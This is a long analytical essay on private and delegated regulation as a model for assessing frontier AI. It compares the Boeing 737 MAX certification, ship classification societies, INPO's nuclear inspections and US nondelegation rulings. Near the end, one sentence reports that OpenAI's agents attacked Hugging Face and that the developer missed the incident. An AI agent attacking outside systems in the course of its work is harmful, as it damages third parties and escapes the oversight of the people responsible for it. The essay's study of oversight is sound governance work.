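An assessor that relied on a few AI developers for its fees would be far less independent than financial auditors are normally expected to be. The international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An assessor would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%. With only five developers in the market, it would have to earn much of its income elsewhere, for instance by assessing hiring software or medical AI, or by working in several countries. Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators will hold licences from many governments, which would make this easier.

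A small market also has advantages. A government can read every assessment when there are only a few each year, and a developer that changes assessor will attract attention. Switching doesn't help a developer avoid strict assessment if all three assessors are strict. But a single lenient assessor gives developers that option, and the other two then have to decide whether to lower their standards or lose clients.

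Reputation may push standards up for some AI products. A hospital buying diagnostic software has good reason to prefer a strict assessor, because it will suffer if the software fails, much as strong insurers sought S&P's tougher rating. But few customers would pay more for a stricter test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers to the developer and its customers. Insurers might, if they had to cover the damage.

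Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have less reason to shop for a lenient assessor, since they could release a model despite a bad assessment and couldn't hide the report by switching assessors. A developer could still ask assessors about their methods before signing a contract and choose the one least likely to find problems.

Limits on switching would make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient assessor. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old auditor, who then states publicly whether the company's account is accurate. An AI law could require the same, make the old assessor hand over its files, and forbid a switch while a serious finding is unresolved.

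A fixed contract would protect an assessor that delivers bad news, but it would also slow competition over better tests. If five developers signed three-year contracts at different times, fewer than two would come up for renewal each year on average. A new assessor with an excellent method might run out of money before it won a client. The cost of insurance was a cruder barrier for English law firms, because it discouraged switching for good and bad reasons alike. Requiring disclosure and a handover would be a more precise way to discourage switching for bad reasons.

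If New York published each garage's pass rate, careful drivers could avoid the lenient garages, but drivers of dirty cars could find them more easily. Publishing how often each AI assessor passes its clients would likewise help developers find lenient assessors. Publishing the number of faults each assessor finds would have the opposite problem, because it would create the hidden bounty that Bova and colleagues warn against. It would be more useful to publish how often each assessor's results agreed with independent back-checks, which did much to keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat. This would expose lenient assessors without penalizing careful ones whose clients are very safe.

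Minimum tests would stop an assessor from winning work by leaving out the most expensive checks. They could also become the most that anyone does, since extra tests would raise an assessor's costs and uncover more problems for its clients to fix. The government could instead require every assessor to run a shared set of secret tests, replace some of them each year, and leave the rest of the assessment open to competition. New York's standard test didn't stop garages from cheating, so officials would have to repeat some of the shared tests themselves. But the shared results would let them compare assessors that otherwise use different methods. Officials could start by examining any assessor whose clients regularly did well on its own tests and badly on the shared ones.

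## What does aviation show about delegated certification?

An American aircraft maker can't choose a more lenient regulator, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the only one. The FAA sets the airworthiness requirements, but authorised employees of companies such as Boeing do much of the checking. They examine their own company's designs, analyses and test results and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they comply.

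For decades the FAA appointed designees individually. Their companies paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. In the mid-2000s the agency began authorising whole units within companies instead, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. The company now chooses and manages the unit's members, and the FAA supervises the unit.

Clark and Hadfield list early warnings about this change. In 2011 the transport department's inspector general found that companies had appointed or kept people despite poor records or objections from FAA engineers. In 2015 the same office found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing delegated work, had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

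The FAA still decides which requirements apply to a new design, and writes special conditions when the existing rules don't cover a new feature. It can keep any compliance decision for itself. It also grants the type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can let the manufacturer issue the airworthiness certificate.

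### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers begin a safety assessment by listing the ways each function could fail and ranking each failure by its worst likely effect. The more severe the effect, the lower the probability they may accept. The usual scale is as follows.

| Severity | Possible effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
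| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Nobody could test an aircraft for long enough to demonstrate the last figure. The zero-failure calculation requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years.

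Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the probability of a dangerous failure. In an invented example, an aircraft has two sensors, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1 in 10 billion per hour, a tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the probability rises to about 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the limit.

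Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate comparable to that of hardware. Engineers instead follow a stricter development process for software whose errors would have more severe consequences. If they rank a failure's severity too low, they accept a higher probability of hardware failure and check the software less rigorously.

### How MCAS passed

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, and Boeing wrote software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first intended it for sharp turns at high speed.

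The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes an internal meeting in June 2013 at which Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

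Boeing's safety assessment classed a malfunction of MCAS as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how Boeing met that limit. Boeing had multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the system could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests and didn't belong in this calculation.

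Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, and Boeing expected pilots to cope with that.

During flight tests, the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A revised hazard assessment concluded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could lose the aircraft, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, but Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

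The FAA never received the revised assessment. Boeing also withheld an analysis of the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, in which a sensor failure was rated potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could activate it.

The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but its safety engineers did not, and one of them recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing. Another official who didn't know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual. Some of the last flight tests used the older, weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

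Meanwhile the FAA was handing over more of the work. By late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, all 91. (The international team puts the initial share somewhat higher, at about 40%.)

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power.

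A new crew flew the aircraft the following morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The next month it began its own detailed review of MCAS, and several of its engineers first learned how the whole system worked.

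On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

### Would another assessor have stopped it?

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had followed the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. If so, an independent assessor applying the same rules might also have approved the aircraft.

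The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance. The agency meant it for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it and traced part of it to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to react, even to faults they expected.

The rule for updated aircraft was another weakness, because it requires a manufacturer to reassess only what it has changed and the areas affected by the change. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, and MCAS did not affect it, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess the sensor even though MCAS now depended on it. The guidance on safety assessments was also out of date. A working group had recommended improvements in 2001, but the FAA did not adopt a new rule until 2024.

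Other failures did come from delegation. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings, but did not pass them to the FAA. These problems were central to both crashes. The international team found signs that managers were putting undue pressure on employees in this role. Under Boeing's procedures, these employees were also supposed to try to solve a problem internally before taking it to the FAA's experts.

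The FAA had too few people to check Boeing's work for itself. The Boeing unit authorised to act on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That office covered every Boeing airliner and also made the compliance decisions that the FAA had not delegated.

The international team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, despite the weak rules. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated. If the FAA's specialists had understood this, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. A delegate can decide whether a design meets an existing rule, but only the authority that sets the requirements can decide that the rule doesn't fit the design. The FAA therefore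 needed to review new features itself, but *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant.

Clark and Hadfield conclude that an independent company should do this work. They imagine a safety firm that has to guarantee both that a new aircraft is safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly it within a day. Its staff would not answer to managers who want the plane approved quickly. The training target may matter more than the firm's independence, because the firm would have to test the aircraft on ordinary pilots, which could have exposed the four-second assumption. But the firm would still have needed to learn about the more powerful MCAS, and it could hardly have risked offending Boeing when so few companies make large airliners.

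### The reforms and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a compliance decision that depends on them. It must also approve the individual members of a company's authorised unit, which restores some of the control the FAA had when it appointed designees itself.

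The act also created an FAA expert panel, which reported its findings in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members from retaliation, but the panel found that managers could still punish them, for instance through pay. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

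Some problems have persisted since the law passed. The DOT inspector general's summary of its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, still lists a recommendation to update the rule for changed aircraft as open. A company can also still influence a test after the regulator takes it back. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

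In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. This was a production fault, so better approval of the design would not have prevented it. The FAA's final check didn't catch it either. The agency had taken back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, so it had cleared this aircraft itself, but a final inspection doesn't normally involve taking off panels to look for bolts.

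After the accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. That October, the Department of Transportation inspector general's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's oversight of Boeing's factories was not effective. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA could not track whether violations recurred and had set no criteria for returning Boeing's delegated powers.

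The FAA began to return Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates in September 2025. Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates, and the FAA found that the two sides reached similar results (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing regained the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month.

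Having Boeing and the FAA inspect aircraft in alternating weeks is a sensible way to restore trust gradually, but it is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where engineers repeated the auditors' readings. Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft, and Boeing knew when its turn came. If both had overlooked the same bolts behind a panel, their results would still have matched. The FAA could have run a better trial by re-examining a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had just cleared.

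The FAA still approves Boeing's new designs despite the return of this power. It approved the largest version of the 737 MAX, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### The case for delegation

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate certification work, and flying is extremely safe. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. American airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. The review team did not consider extensive delegation dangerous in itself, provided the FAA stayed engaged. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the transport secretary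 had appointed, also supported keeping the system.

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would also have to recruit many of those employees from the companies they would be checking, because most of the specialists work there.

The safety record is good evidence that a delegated system can work, but weaker evidence for the way the FAA delegates now. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft in service before designees stopped reporting directly to it. Elwell's estimate is an argument against ending delegation altogether, but not against doubling an office of 45 people, which would cost about $8 million a year at the same rate per employee.

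Aviation has advantages that AI assessors lack. Engineers can estimate how likely an aircraft is to fail from the known failure rates of its parts, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and publish their findings, and the FAA can correct its rules. Even so, the four-second assumption lasted for decades. AI assessors will have to make similar assumptions, such as how long a determined attacker will keep trying, and for the rarest harms they may have no accidents to learn from.

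The FAA's delegates work for the company they check, whereas a private regulator would be a separate firm. The 737 MAX case is therefore strong evidence against letting AI developers certify themselves, but weaker evidence about outside assessors. Outside assessors can still fail, as TÜV Rheinland did when it missed the industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants.

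## What do shipping and nuclear power show?

Unlike aircraft certification, shipping offers a choice of outside inspectors. Dozens of private organisations compete to certify merchant ships, and an owner can switch from one to another. By contrast, after a serious accident in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear reactors set up a single inspector for all of them and agreed to keep its findings private.

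### An owner's choice of flag and inspector

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country where its owner registers it. That country, the flag state, must ensure that the ship meets international conventions on safety and pollution. Few flag states have surveyors in every major port, so most authorise classification societies to inspect and certify ships. The flag state remains responsible for this work.

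Classification societies are older than the conventions. Lloyd's Register traces its origins to 1760, when insurers in London wanted to know which ships were sound. The societies still write their own rules for hulls and machinery, and the main safety convention requires ships to meet the structural rules of a recognised society. The societies therefore write much of the standard they apply when they inspect a hull's strength.

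The owner picks and pays a society that the flag state accepts. The society's surveyors inspect the ship every year, and much more thoroughly about every five years. If one society demands expensive repairs, the owner can try another. If the flag state, which supervises the societies, is strict about which ones it accepts, the owner can register the ship elsewhere, because many countries compete for registration fees.

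### The Erika and the Prestige

The Erika, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 1998 it had moved from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian one, RINA. French investigators concluded that corrosion had weakened the hull. Less than a month before the sinking, a RINA surveyor had noticed corrosion and asked for the steel's thickness to be measured, but RINA let the ship keep trading until a check planned for January.

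RINA had therefore seen a warning sign and could have suspended the ship's certificates, but that would have stopped its client from earning money. Nobody can tell whether the fear of losing a client affected the decision, but the arrangement gave RINA a reason to wait.

On 13 November 2002 the hull of another old tanker, the Prestige, opened in a storm off north-west Spain. The ship flew the Bahamian flag and held certificates from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had completed a five-year survey in 2001 and an annual one in May 2002. Spain refused the ship shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke up six days later. More than 60,000 tonnes of oil escaped.

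The Prestige is weaker evidence against the inspectors, because the ship might have survived in a sheltered bay. Spain blamed ABS for certifying a worn-out hull, and ABS blamed Spain for sending a damaged ship into a storm. Both owners had gone to members of the association of leading societies, RINA and ABS, rather than to an obscure society that would certify anything, so a good reputation was not enough to prevent either disaster.

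The EU responded by speeding up the removal of single-hull tankers and supervising the societies more closely. Under rules adopted in 2009, EU flag states may authorise only societies that the EU recognises. The European Commission reassesses each society at least every two years and can fine it or withdraw its recognition. When a ship changes society, the old society must give the new one the ship's full history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs. But a society that loses EU recognition can still work for flag states outside the EU.

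### What port inspectors find

Governments can also check ships that other countries have certified. Officials board foreign ships in port and can detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it, which costs the owner days of income. An agreement called the Paris MoU coordinates these inspections among 27 active members, all European except Canada. Officials made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Repeatedly detained ships can lose access to ports across the region.

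Officials also record when the society that certified a ship shares responsibility for the fault. The Paris MoU publishes the results for each society, including these from 2023 to 2025.

| Society | Inspections of its ships | Detentions linked to its work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.1% |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.1% |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.4% |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% |
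| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

The societies certify different fleets, and a society with many old cargo ships has more faults to miss. Even so, a government that knew nothing about ship surveys could use this table to decide which societies to examine first.

The Paris MoU grades each society by comparing its detention rate with a yardstick of 2%, allowing for chance. A society with N inspections gets the low grade if its detentions exceed 0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98). The limit for the Bulgarian Register's 273 inspections is about ten, and it had eleven detentions.

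The formula for the top grade is lenient. A society with 5,000 inspections could have 80 detentions, or 1.6%, and still earn that grade, although the average detention rate in 2025 was 0.43%. Eleven societies had the top grade, eighteen were in the middle and only three were low. The Paris MoU reports a measurable decline in the quality of some societies that hasn't yet changed their grades, and it plans a new grading method for July 2027.

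The grades matter to owners because officials use them to decide which ships to inspect. The latest grades have counted towards each ship's risk profile since 1 July 2026, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors. A ship with a poorly graded society is likely to be inspected more often, so a lenient survey that saves the owner money may later delay the ship in port.

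Port inspections seem to improve the ships inspected. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, examined 874 repeat inspections and found 63% fewer faults at the next inspection. Some ships might have improved anyway, since owners repair them between visits. Records of 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents show a measurable effect on very serious accidents, but none on less serious ones.

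Port inspections haven't stopped shipowners from switching flags and classification societies. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) followed 7,500 ships over six years. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and those that had changed before were more likely to change again. This fits the idea that owners switch to avoid inspections, though it doesn't show that the new societies were more lenient.

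A society's published record depends on both the ships and the inspectors. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which used data from European and Asian ports, found that a ship's society and flag were among the main factors behind detention. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (2017) found that member states also differed significantly in how often their inspectors found a fault or detained a ship. Two equally good societies could therefore have different detention rates because their clients call at different ports.

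The detention rate rose from 2.94% in 2020 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not attribute the rise to any single type of fault. It also warns that some substandard ships now pass along members' coasts without entering a port, where officials would normally inspect them. Evasion is most visible among ships under sanctions. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping accelerates as shadow fleet matures under sanctions pressure* reports that more than 70% of ships sanctioned in one year changed flag, and more than 20% did so at least twice. Their owners are mainly avoiding sanctions, but the flag changes show how little a flag state can do once a ship has left its register.

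### One inspector for every American reactor

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as obey stricter government rules. By December the companies that owned reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Reactor owners had reason to fear one another's mistakes, because another accident could turn the public against every reactor, including well-run ones. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study based on more than a hundred interviews, Rees argues that this shared danger made self-regulation work surprisingly well. The owners also shared a financial risk. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if claims from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog about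 nuclear power, argues that the law made the owners one another's insurers and drove them to create INPO.

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which now has 22 members. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, published in May 2026. Members' dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year, and their chief executives fill most of the seats on its board. About 305 of its 375 staff are permanent, and the others are mostly on loan from members for 18 to 24 months.

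The NRC checks whether a plant obeys the law, while INPO judges it against higher standards that INPO writes with its members. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews by 18 to 25 experts alternate with visits whose size depends on the plant's record. The teams, which include experts from other plants, examine maintenance and management and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO monitors data from every plant, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, as INPO's strategy chief explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

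Each plant then receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, INPO's president read out every plant's grade once a year in a private meeting with only the companies' chief executives. About 40% of plants had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1. A chief executive who might dismiss a junior inspector's report would find it harder to dismiss peers whose own plants were at risk.

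A bad grade also costs money. INPO gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the reactor owners also own jointly. The insurer covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power, and charges less for plants with good grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none has tried. This insurance covers the owners' losses, though, so the premiums don't directly reflect the harm an accident could do to the public.

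INPO can send more inspectors to a weak plant, impose a recovery plan, take its concerns to the company's board or suspend its membership. It has no legal power to close a reactor. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, its inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and this pressure forced out several top executives.

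### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's latest median, on a slightly different measure, is above 93%. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since.

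A reactor that rarely breaks down is probably well maintained, but time in operation is an imperfect measure of safety. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Regular visits from INPO had not prevented this. The NRC had let the owner run the reactor for about six weeks past the inspection date the NRC first proposed. The delay made the plant's operating record look better, because the reactor kept running with the damage undiscovered.

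Several other changes could explain part of the improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the extra rules and tougher enforcement that followed the accident. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few large companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these two changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly by making shutdowns rarer and shorter.

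INPO covered every American nuclear plant, so there is no similar group of plants outside it for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't fully replace such a comparison. The evidence that INPO changed behaviour is stronger than any estimate of how much safer it made reactors. Peach Bottom shows that INPO could help force out a company's managers, and its grades affect insurance premiums, which gives every owner a reason to fix problems early.

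The industry also left some problems unfixed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more of at least 62 plants. INPO reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. It is also struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

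### What the public can't see

INPO argues that secrecy improves its inspections. Plant workers speak more openly if their words won't appear in a newspaper, and managers can admit weaknesses without defending themselves in public. A company whose reports were public might also aim only to meet the legal minimum, since anything less than excellent would look like a failure.

NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plants, and if INPO discovers a violation of federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC. But *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a policy that barred inspectors from taking copies of INPO's reports away or basing regulatory action on them. The GAO found no evidence at the time that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

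The GAO did find that secrecy had reduced what the public could learn. The NRC issued about 90 safety notices a year, but over two years it had dropped about twelve because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the dropped notices concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, and people living near those plants did not get the warning that the companies received. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

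A good private inspector can also weaken the public one. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 it is planning fewer inspections again. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justifies many of the changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The public can't check whether he is right, and with fewer inspections the NRC will have less evidence of its own if INPO's standards slip.

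### Which conditions does AI share?

The two industries divided the work as follows.

| | Shipping | American nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | Governments, through conventions; societies wrote many of the rules for hulls | The NRC set the legal minimum; INPO and its members set a higher standard |
| Who chose the inspector | The shipowner | The industry as a whole |
| Who saw the results | Anyone, for port inspections | Plant owners, their insurer and, with restrictions, the NRC |
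| What followed a bad finding | The society could withdraw its certificate, but the owner could try another; a port could detain the ship | Pressure from peers, higher premiums and more visits; the NRC could shut the plant |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. If they all used the same inspector, none could threaten to switch to a more lenient one. But they would also control that inspector together, and it might tolerate a risky practice they all shared.

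AI developers share some reputational risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to restrictions on all of them. But their interests are less closely tied than those of reactor owners in 1979. Most electricity companies then had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping a distant plant. An AI developer that warns a rival about a fault may help that rival release a better model sooner. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers also don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

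Newcomers may feel even less of this pressure. Nine companies are taking part in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, but Camacho reports that only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers as of April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. A start-up with no reactor running has little to lose from an accident elsewhere and no experience of INPO's benefits. A voluntary inspector for AI would probably also struggle to recruit new developers, and one of them could cause the disaster that the others feared.

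There is little independent data on AI failures. Port officials can board and inspect ships, and reactor owners must report certain events to the NRC, which also keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Most records of what an AI model has done belong to its developer, and even the developer can miss an incident, as OpenAI did with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If an AI inspector copied INPO's secrecy, the government would therefore have much less data to check the inspector's findings against than the NRC has for INPO's.

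Governments could create some of that evidence by inspecting models the way ports inspect ships. A country that had no say in choosing a model's private regulator could still test the model before companies sold it there. It could then publish how often each regulator had missed a serious fault. These tests would not cover models that a developer uses only inside its own company, just as port inspections do not cover ships that never enter a port.

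## Who is answerable when a private regulator is wrong?

A private regulator can stop a safe product or pass a dangerous one. In the United States, a company whose product was stopped could argue that Congress had no right to give a private body that power. Laws differ widely on whether people injured by a product can sue the regulator that passed it.

### Public power in private hands

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts don't let a private body exercise federal power on its own. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers agree with miners on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts therefore ask whether a government agency has the final say.

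The Supreme Court returned to this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services, for instance in rural areas. A private nonprofit estimates how much money the programme needs, and the FCC's rules treat the resulting charge as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the FCC can revise the estimate and makes the final decision. A private body can therefore do the technical work behind a legal obligation as long as officials can overrule it.

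Lower courts disagree about enforcement by private regulators. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, and the court accepted the rulemaking provisions. But in a 2024 opinion, Judge Duncan objected to the enforcement provisions because the Authority could still search premises, levy fines and seek injunctions "without the FTC's say-so" (quoted in American Farriers Journal, *Fifth Circuit Court Again Rules HISA Unconstitutional*).

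The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its decision in light of *Consumers' Research*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again found HISA's enforcement provisions unconstitutional (Thornton, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). Six months earlier the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had upheld the same powers. Its chief judge wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law (*Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The law firm FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026).

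The two courts mainly disagree about timing. The FTC can reverse a penalty after the Authority imposes it, which satisfies the Sixth Circuit but not the Fifth. For some penalties, a reversal comes too late to help. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped a private body that oversees stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the government had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would have closed the firm at once.

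The table applies these rulings to a private regulator of AI. No court has yet considered one.

| Power of the private regulator | Fifth Circuit's approach | Sixth Circuit's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Propose test methods that an agency can reject or change | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Report a danger to an official, who decides what to do | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Fine a company or block a product, with agency review afterwards | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
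| Fine a company or block a product, with no agency review | Unlawful | Unlawful |

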